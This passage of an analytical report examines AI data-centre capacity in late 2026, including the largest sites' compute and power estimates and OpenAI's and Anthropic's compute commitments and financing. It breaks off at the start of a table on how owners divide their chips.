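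Few jobs need a whole site. A developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting some of the site's capacity to others (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The largest sites in late 2026

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | Chip owner | Main users | Date |
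|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | about 580,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | Nov 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 101,000 B200s and 302,000 B300s | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | Nov 2026 |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle, Indiana | about 1.05 million Trainium2s, perhaps 100,000 Trainium3s | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | Oct 2026 |
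| Prometheus, Ohio | hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs | 770,000 | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | Nov 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | about 304,000 B200s | 769,000 | 636 MW | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | about 176,000 B200s | 446,000 | 369 MW | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Apr 2026 |
| Google Pryor (North) | mostly TPUs | 310,000 | – | Google | Google | May 2026 |
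| Lake Mariner | 126,000 Ironwood TPUs | 293,000 | 210 MW | unclear | Anthropic | Oct 2026 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s, 30,000 B200s | 276,000 | 340 MW | SpaceX | Anthropic | June 2026 |

(The date is when Epoch AI thinks the site reached this size, or the date of its latest figure. Where the number of chips is approximate, it comes from dividing the site's H100e by the chip's rated speed.)

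The top five sites in the table are the largest Epoch AI knows of, but the ranking below them is incomplete. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Amazon's Madison site and DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia to reach about 500,000 H100e each by autumn, which would put both ahead of Fairwater Wisconsin. The database doesn't list an owner for the chips at Nusajaya.

The ranking depends on whether it measures power or compute. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but 20% less compute, because Trainium2 delivers less compute per watt than Nvidia's newest GPUs. New Carlisle led the ranking by power in early November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

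Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time. Differences of a few per cent are too small to establish a ranking, so New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta could be in any order. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene are more certain, because SpaceX has disclosed most of its chips at Colossus 2 and Oracle has confirmed six of Abilene's eight buildings.

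Estimates are least reliable where the type of chip is in doubt. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's Wuhu site in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It had concluded that the site contained far fewer of Huawei's faster chips than it previously estimated, and many of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker model made for China.

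Estimates of when a site reached a given size can also change. One Epoch AI estimate had Abilene at 510,000 H100e and 590 MW in March 2026, but Epoch AI now thinks it had half that compute, because Oracle said in late April that only 200 MW was operational. On the new estimate, Abilene reached 509,000 H100e in May with 412 MW of IT power, which supports the view that the 590 MW included cooling. The site also started more slowly in 2025, with about 127,000 H100e running in September, a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first nine months of that year. Chips for the second building may have arrived by then, so the low September figure is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate of Oracle's purchases.

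Amazon said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. By late December the site had grown to 471,000 H100e, which takes about 720,000 chips. That H100e figure is often rounded to 500,000, so it is easy to confuse with the October chip count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists only Trainium2 chips at the site, but Epoch AI has probably assumed Trainium3 in the two newest buildings. Those buildings have about 40% more compute per megawatt than the others, the same ratio that Epoch AI assumes for later buildings with Trainium3.

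### What does "fully operational" mean?

Companies often call a site fully operational when only its first phase is running. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025 with seven of its 30 planned buildings running. Its compute has since more than doubled.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, likewise called Fairwater Wisconsin "fully operational" in June 2026 and said it made the state home to "the world's most powerful supercomputer", according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). Rated compute does not support the "most powerful" claim, though Smith may have had another measure in mind. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one of eleven planned buildings as running. The site had 446,000 H100e, compared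 with 769,000 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and 1.1 million at Colossus 2. The two Fairwater sites together had only slightly more than Colossus 2.

The $3.3 billion in that headline can't include the chips either. At $33,000 each, 176,000 B200s would cost $5.8 billion, and Epoch AI puts the whole cost of the first building at $14 billion.

### How much compute does xAI have?

xAI had about 554,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, almost exactly half at Colossus 1 and half at Colossus 2. These two sites were nearly its whole fleet. It also had a small site in Atlanta, with 11,000 H100s and some older A100s, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia, and reportedly another in Portland. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 615,000 H100e in December 2025, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Some of that may have been rented, so the two Memphis sites probably held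 at least 90% of the running chips that xAI owned.

Satellite images have since made the figure of 554,000 more certain. The main doubt was whether a second batch of 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 was running by December. Much of the new cooling equipment was still unfinished in mid-January, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the batch's start to early April 2026. The images cannot show chips in storage, and Nvidia's restated sales suggest that xAI may have had many of them.

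Cooling can limit how many of its installed chips a site can run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1's operating capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for several weeks in autumn 2025 while workers replaced chillers with cooling towers.

SpaceX told investors that at least 220,000 more GPUs would follow the first two batches at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI thinks these were running by mid-June 2026. The site then had about 440,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. With the latest additions, SpaceX has about 1.75 million H100e running in Memphis, more than three times as much as at the end of 2025. That is close to the rough estimate of 1.8 million for CoreWeave's running fleet in September.

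SpaceX's power figures broadly agree with Epoch AI's estimates. SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate" compute at the end of June, and Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 1.29 gigawatts. By the end of September SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), while Epoch AI's November estimates add up to 1.59. The figures were much further apart at the end of March, when SpaceX reported 1 gigawatt and Epoch AI estimates less than 0.6 was running. Nameplate capacity probably includes equipment SpaceX has installed but not yet switched on.

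The company's record on targets is mixed. It reached Elon Musk's goal of 300,000 Blackwell GPUs by summer 2025 about a year late, between April and June 2026. But xAI has met its target of expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e in 2026. SpaceX's target of more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 looks realistic, since it needed to add about 0.3 gigawatts in the last quarter, as much as it added in the third.

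The target for 2027 is much harder to believe. In August Musk suggested that SpaceX might have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of that year. In November he said he was fully confident of bringing 10 gigawatts online in 2027 alone, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The article cites analysts at SemiAccurate who think this is possible if everything goes well. SpaceX would have to build about eight times as fast as it did in the third quarter of 2026. It would need around $380 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 2 costs about $38 billion per gigawatt. It spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or $63 billion at an annual rate. SpaceX says new compute pays for itself in less than a year, which would help with funding. Epoch AI projects only about 0.3 gigawatts more at Colossus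 2, so nearly all of the 10 would have to come from other sites.

### How fast has the record grown?

Pilz and colleagues collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025). According to the summary quoted by Human Progress, the performance of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year.

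Epoch AI's later data show faster growth. The largest site's compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

| Date | Largest known site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
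| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The growth rate is uncertain because Epoch AI fitted it to only ten record-holders, whose sizes and dates are estimates. When Epoch AI varied those estimates at random, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, so the fitted rate alone does not prove that growth has sped up since the earlier study.

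Power gives better evidence of an acceleration. Colossus 1 had 139 MW when it took the record in September 2024, and Colossus 2 now has nine times as much. Doubling every year would have produced less than a fivefold increase. Part of the difference may come from measuring whole campuses, which can contain several clusters, instead of individual supercomputers.

Growth will probably slow in 2027. If the record kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the largest site would have about 4.9 million H100e by November 2027. Epoch AI said in June that no site was likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected a site in Cedar Rapids to bring the record back towards the trend. At the end of October it cut its projection for that site from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million. Sites can also grow more slowly than it forecasts. In June it expected Prometheus to reach 1 million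 H100e by October, but the site had 770,000 in November.

Pilz and colleagues expected the largest supercomputer of 2030 to need 9 gigawatts if the trend continued. The largest site Epoch AI now tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. Two doublings from there would give about 9 gigawatts, so the plans are in line with the older forecast. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has begun, so a bigger one could still appear.

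### How much of its owner's compute is at a flagship site?

The end of 2025 is the latest date with estimates of both the sites and the owners' total holdings.

| Owner | Flagship site | H100e at the site | H100e owned in all | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 and 2 | 554,000 | 554,000 | nearly 100% |
| Oracle | Abilene | 255,000 | just over 1 million | about 25% |
| Amazon | New Carlisle | 471,000 | about 2.5 million | 19% |
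| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | just under 3.5 million | 11% |
| CoreWeave | Denton, Texas | 40,000 | 852,000 | 5% |
| Google | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 4.98 million | 4% |
| Meta | Prometheus | 92,000 | 2.31 million | 4% |

xAI's share is near 100% partly because Epoch AI works out the company's total from these same two sites. The other shares are a little too low, because the totals include chips that were not yet running. Counting only running chips would raise Google's share to 5–6%.

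A site's share also depends heavily on the date. Prometheus had grown to about 410,000 H100e by mid-January 2026, equal to 18% of what Meta owned a few weeks earlier. Abilene has quadrupled since the end of 2025, so it may now hold a larger share of Oracle's compute. It received 131,000 GPUs, up to 44% of the more than 300,000 that Oracle delivered to all its customers in roughly the same period.

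The size of a company's largest site is a poor guide to how much compute it owns in total. At the end of 2025, xAI owned about twice as much compute as its largest site held, while Google owned 24 times as much as its own largest site held. Amazon had the largest single site, followed by Microsoft, xAI and Oracle, and Google's was smaller than all four.

Google's compute is spread over many medium-sized sites. By mid-June 2026 Epoch AI's database had 14 Google sites in operation, with a total of about 1.8 million H100e. Pryor (North) was the largest, and Columbus and New Albany had a little over 200,000 H100e each. Google's TPUs alone were probably equivalent to 6 million H100s by August, so most of its compute must have been at other sites or not yet installed. Many of the other chips are presumably in older or smaller data centres, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out.

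At the end of 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle campus held about half of the company's Trainium2 chips but only a fifth of its total compute. An error in the estimate for the campus would therefore matter a lot for a Trainium count built up from individual sites, but hardly at all for an estimate of how many Nvidia GPUs Amazon owns.

The same is true of the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that the sites in its database held 5.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026, equal to only 26% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. It has looked hardest for the biggest sites and has probably found most of them, so the missing three-quarters must be mainly in places too small or too old to attract attention.

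## What computing capacity have OpenAI and Anthropic committed to?

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $900.9 billion, most of it on compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts the face value of OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730.4 billion. By comparison, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in the whole year. Most of the contracted capacity does not exist yet.

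### The agreements of 2025

| Developer | Date | Partner | Gigawatts | Dollars | Period | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January | Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle and others) | 10 | $500 billion | four years | Announced plan |
| OpenAI | March–September | CoreWeave | – | up to $22.4 billion | about five years | Signed, partly cancellable |
| OpenAI | July | Oracle | 4.5 | about $300 billion | about five years | Signed, exit terms undisclosed |
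| OpenAI | September | Nvidia | at least 10 | up to $100 billion, invested by Nvidia | from 2026 | Letter of intent |
| OpenAI | October | AMD | 6 | – | from late 2026 | Signed, delivered in stages |
| OpenAI | October | Broadcom | 10 | – | late 2026 to 2029 | Term sheet |
| OpenAI | October | Microsoft | – | $250 billion | – | Signed, exit terms undisclosed |
| OpenAI | November | Amazon | – | $38 billion | seven years | Signed, exit terms undisclosed |
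| Anthropic | October | Google | over 1 | tens of billions | from 2026 | "Up to" a million TPUs, part purchase order and part rental |
| Anthropic | November | Fluidstack | – | $50 billion | from 2026 | Announced building plan |
| Anthropic | November | Microsoft, with Nvidia chips | about 1 | $30 billion | – | Payment due regardless of use, with exceptions |

(The sizes are those that the companies announced or the press reported at the time. A dash means that there was no public figure.)

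The largest gigawatt figures in the table come from the least binding commitments. A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies hope to do, and either can usually withdraw. "Up to" sets a maximum on what the customer may buy, but no minimum. If a contract does have a minimum, the customer must pay for that amount even if it leaves the chips idle.

AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, because OpenAI has made no public filing. That is the sum of its agreements with Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion after an increase in 2026). The other $42.4 billion in AIStockWire's count is with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. The count therefore excludes OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which come to 26 gigawatts. Chip purchases may fall outside AIStockWire's definition of a compute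 contract, but the omission still shows how little of the capacity announced in 2025 has a published price.

### What became of OpenAI's agreements?

Oracle has delivered the most capacity, and its Abilene campus, with about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power, was complete by November 2026. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle now total 6 gigawatts, most of them still in development, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. The 4.5 gigawatts in the table excludes Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts, so the higher total may not mean that OpenAI has enlarged the agreement.

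Stargate now refers to several projects rather than a single contract. The largest new site is the ten-gigawatt Ohio campus that OpenAI leased for 20 years in August 2026. Deutscher reported that its first 800 megawatts should start operating in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032. The campus will therefore contribute little before Stargate's original four years end in January 2029.

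OpenAI expanded its agreement with Amazon from $38 billion to $138 billion over eight years, including two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft has no published schedule. Its CoreWeave agreement is still worth at most $22.4 billion.

The agreements with chip designers have produced much less so far. In November 2026 TensorWave, a small neocloud that uses AMD chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). TensorWave describes this as roughly 8% of the six-gigawatt AMD programme. But TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed today, and none of OpenAI's capacity is due before 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). The companies have not disclosed whether the 457 megawatts formally count towards the six gigawatts.

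Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno, in its 2027 fiscal year, about an eighth of the ten gigawatts announced. According to 鲍 and 张, Broadcom has also warned that the timing will depend on the supply of land, power and finished buildings.

Nvidia's letter of intent does not appear to have become a purchase contract. In August 2026 Nvidia took on a different obligation, a guarantee for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus.

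In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect total spending of about $600 billion, and by July its forecast had risen to $856 billion in a presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Other press reports from the summer put the forecast at $750 billion by 2030. The two higher figures probably cover different periods or different costs.

Unlike these forecasts, an estimate by Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler starts from OpenAI's disclosed contracts. He estimated that they would cost OpenAI $614 billion by 2030 if everything ran on schedule, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Delays would push some of this spending back, since OpenAI pays as it receives capacity.

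### Anthropic's larger agreements of 2026

Anthropic had much smaller commitments than OpenAI at the start of 2026. It then signed or enlarged these agreements:

| Partner | Capacity | Dollars | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 GW, with Broadcom | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Due regardless of use |
| Amazon | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Due regardless of use |
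| Microsoft | about 1 GW | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Due, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Broadcom | leased chips | $125.2 billion | five years | Lease |
| Lambda and Nscale (neoclouds) | at least 0.46 GW | about $80 billion | six years | Partly conditional on financing and buildings |
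| AMD | 2 GW | – | – | Conditional on price and financing |

The minimums for the three cloud companies come from Anthropic's share prospectus, which it amended twice in November 2026 before its stock-market listing. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay them the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

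The five gigawatts from Google and Broadcom are in addition to the 2025 commitment of "up to a million TPUs". Anthropic expects to buy another $125–150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, but leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft grew from $30 billion to $45 billion. Its payment period began in November 2026, a year after the two companies signed.

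Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). If Anthropic had all five gigawatts for the whole period, a total of $110 billion would work out to $2.2 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with about $13 billion in OpenAI's contract with Oracle. Amazon's Trainium chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but not six times cheaper, so Anthropic will either use much less than five gigawatts for most of the decade or pay much more than the minimum it committed to.

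The size of some agreements is less clear. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as a partner that Anthropic added in April 2026 but gives no amount. Fluidstack's $50 billion plan covers sites in Texas and New York, and Anthropic has also leased 401 megawatts in Kentucky from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

### Renting from a rival

The SpaceX agreement is unusual because the capacity already existed. In May 2026 Anthropic took over more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, according to Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal*. It soon added part of Colossus 2 and agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Further agreements have raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion.

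Anthropic seems to have paid a premium to get the chips immediately. At the $2 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave's GPUs, the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would cost about $0.36 billion a month. The other $0.89 billion a month would then rent about 400,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, nearly as many as the site had in mid-June. Anthropic cannot have had almost all of them, because SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model there. Rental prices rose in 2026, which may explain part of the premium.

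Anthropic's accounts show that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Anthropic said this cost "significantly more" than its long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the same quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, Anthropic spent about half of its compute budget with a competitor.

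Short-term compute was also one of the main reasons for Anthropic's $567 million operating loss that quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company had made an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter.

### How firm is the $900.9 billion?

Anthropic's first November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, and the second, on 10 November, raised it to $900.9 billion. The company expects to incur about half of this ($451.6 billion) before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, when chips, prices and perhaps Anthropic itself will be very different.

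Leases that had not yet begun make up about $451.2 billion of the total. These leases grew from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was conditional or terminable. Some of it depends on whether suppliers can find financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. This condition is serious because neoclouds have to pay so much to borrow. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk has an interest in the matter, since SpaceX would keep Anthropic as a customer for longer if the neoclouds failed to deliver.

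The total appears to leave out most of the SpaceX rental. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of this to longer-term firm commitments and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what SpaceX would receive before the earliest dates Anthropic could leave, in April and May 2027. If Anthropic stays, it will spend more than the table of obligations implies.

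Published totals for Anthropic vary partly because sources count such items differently. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (Pau) covers agreements up to early September. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) includes the estimated TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031. AIStockWire's total of $671.5 billion counts the SpaceX agreements and other contracts at their maximum value but excludes data centre leases.

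Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments on 31 December 2025, according to Global Data Center Hub. Forlini wrote that it signed $417 billion of agreements on that date, but most of that amount must have come later.

### How many chips is a gigawatt?

Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene in March 2026 gave 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, one gigawatt equals 864,000 H100s, or about 340,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. The ratio suits announcements fairly well because it appears to be based on the whole site's power, including cooling. If an announcement refers to IT power, the latest figures for Abilene give about 1.24 million H100e per gigawatt.

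OpenAI says it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which the ratio converts to 1.64 million H100e. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.7 million, which is based on the mix of chips that OpenAI probably used. The ratio works less well for earlier years, when OpenAI's chips did less computing per watt. It converts the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023 to 173,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 100,000.

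For future capacity, however, Abilene's ratio gives too low an estimate. At that ratio, the 30 gigawatts OpenAI plans to have by 2030 would equal 26 million H100s, more than all the AI compute sold in the world by the end of 2025. The actual figure would be considerably higher because newer chips will do more computation per watt.

### Why the announcements cannot be added up

OpenAI's 2025 announcements with Stargate, Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom add up to 40.5 gigawatts, but OpenAI planned only 30 gigawatts by 2030. The sum is too large because several companies can announce the same capacity as their own, as at Abilene. Oracle's sites are part of Stargate, and most of them will run on Nvidia's chips. The Ohio campus could likewise be counted three times, as an SB Energy lease, a Stargate site and part of Nvidia's ten gigawatts.

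Dollar figures can also be double-counted. A landlord may lease a building to a cloud company, which includes the rent in the price of the compute it sells to Anthropic. AIStockWire therefore lists $201 billion of data-centre leases separately from its $1.57 trillion of compute contracts. Adding the cost of building a site to the rent would also count the same money twice, because the owner recovers that cost, which Parekh puts at more than $50 billion per gigawatt, from the tenant over several years.

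Enlarged agreements are also easy to count twice. Amazon's $138 billion contract with OpenAI includes the original $38 billion. Anthropic's five gigawatts with Google and Broadcom probably overlap with the 3.5 gigawatts that Broadcom disclosed separately in April 2026.

### Promises and delivery

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
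| 2026 | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) | 3–4 GW (OpenAI's estimate), 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) |
| 2027 | "low double-digit" GW (its own forecast) | 7–8 GW (OpenAI's estimate) |
| 2030 | 30 GW (its own plan) | – |

OpenAI's estimates for Anthropic come from a memo it sent to investors in April 2026, which Kim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI wanted to show that it was ahead, so it had a reason to choose low numbers for its rival. Even so, the 1.4-gigawatt estimate may be too high. Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, while 1.4 gigawatts is over 70% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in the year. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google could also explain part of the gap.

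The estimate for 2026 predates the SpaceX agreement and already looks low. By autumn, Anthropic was the main user of New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Lake Mariner, which together had about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power and 1.4 million H100e. These totals exclude its share of Colossus 2 and whatever capacity it rents from Google and Microsoft at other sites.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and is now spending close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic may therefore have closed most of the spending gap with OpenAI.

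To reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, OpenAI would have to grow its capacity by 74% a year, which is slower than in 2024 and 2025, when capacity roughly tripled each year. But it would have to add an average of 5.6 gigawatts a year, compared with 1.3 in 2025. In April it had identified just over 8 of the 30 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that OpenAI could see where another 14 would come from. The remaining 8 or so were unaccounted for at that point.

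Anthropic's firm commitments for the next year are closer to its recent spending. The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 is 1.8 times what it would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has just increased its quarterly compute spending by 77% in three months, so the payments are plausible if its suppliers deliver on time. Some may be late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

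### What if suppliers pay their own customers?

Several suppliers have helped OpenAI and Anthropic pay for what they buy. For example, an Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that rent in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion for every $1 billion of rent it had postponed.

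Other suppliers use other methods:

- Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion later. Its credit facility for Anthropic opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. It will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Forkast reported.
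- Nvidia would reportedly cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the Ohio lease and no other tenant appeared. If SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up a shortfall of as much as $105 billion.

Such sales may make demand look stronger than it is. A supplier that lends a customer money to buy its chips can report revenue before anyone outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the customer then fails, the supplier loses both its investment and future sales. The losses would also spread to any other lenders that financed buildings because they trusted the supplier's guarantee.

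Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends the Ohio guarantee as a way to secure long-lived sites that OpenAI can refill with each new generation of chips. Nvidia would pay only if no other tenant wanted the site, which is unlikely during a shortage. Anthropic's customers already pay for its compute. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, and it spent 58% of that on compute. The potential financing from Broadcom ($42 billion), Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) is less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments.

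This reply is convincing for 2026 but much less so for the 2030s. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay for its compute if demand falls short.

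The worry applies more to OpenAI, because it expects to burn $278 billion of cash and needs outside funding to cover it. Bernstein sees little near-term risk for the largest cloud companies. It is more concerned about specialised suppliers with expensive debt, which could struggle to find tenants once compute is no longer scarce.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic becoming owners?

Neither company owns much compute yet. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Spending all of it on Blackwell GPUs at $50,000 each would have bought fewer than 10,000.

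Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, already calls both OpenAI and Anthropic hyperscalers because they are about to invest heavily in data centres. Anthropic wants more control over its machines. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases buildings and chips and hires specialists such as Fluidstack to run them. Its first data centre of this kind began operating in 2026, and Anthropic expects such sites to provide a growing share of its compute.

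But a company that leases chips does not legally own them. The Broadcom agreement suggests that at least some of the TPUs Anthropic was expected to buy will belong to Broadcom or to a financing company. Forkast describes one such arrangement, in which a separate company borrows money to buy TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom's credit backs the debt. It would be reasonable to assign these chips to Anthropic when estimating who controls them, but not when counting legal owners.

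OpenAI has gone less far. SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus, and Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. In November 2026, however, OpenAI promised to cover the power costs of future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. Oracle has $75 billion of contracts in which customers pay in advance or supply their own GPUs. It has not said how much of this involves OpenAI, but customers that supply GPUs must first buy or lease them.

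Anthropic has taken on some of the risks of an owner. Its Broadcom leases last five years, but some of its contracts for power and buildings last 20. Some of these require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and to cover fuel costs without limit. If Anthropic needs less compute in the 2030s, it can return the chips much sooner than it can stop paying for the power stations.

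## How do the owners divide their chips between their own AI and their customers?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies that also need chips themselves. Microsoft cannot run its own software on a GPU while OpenAI is renting it, and Google earns no revenue from cloud customers on a TPU that is training its next Gemini model. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported.

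A large owner can use its chips to develop new models or to run finished ones in its own products, which is called inference. It may also need them for older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which adverts and posts people see, and it can rent out the rest. No owner publishes the full division, but there is enough evidence to estimate roughly how each fleet was used at the end of 2025.

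| Owner | Estimated use of its running chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
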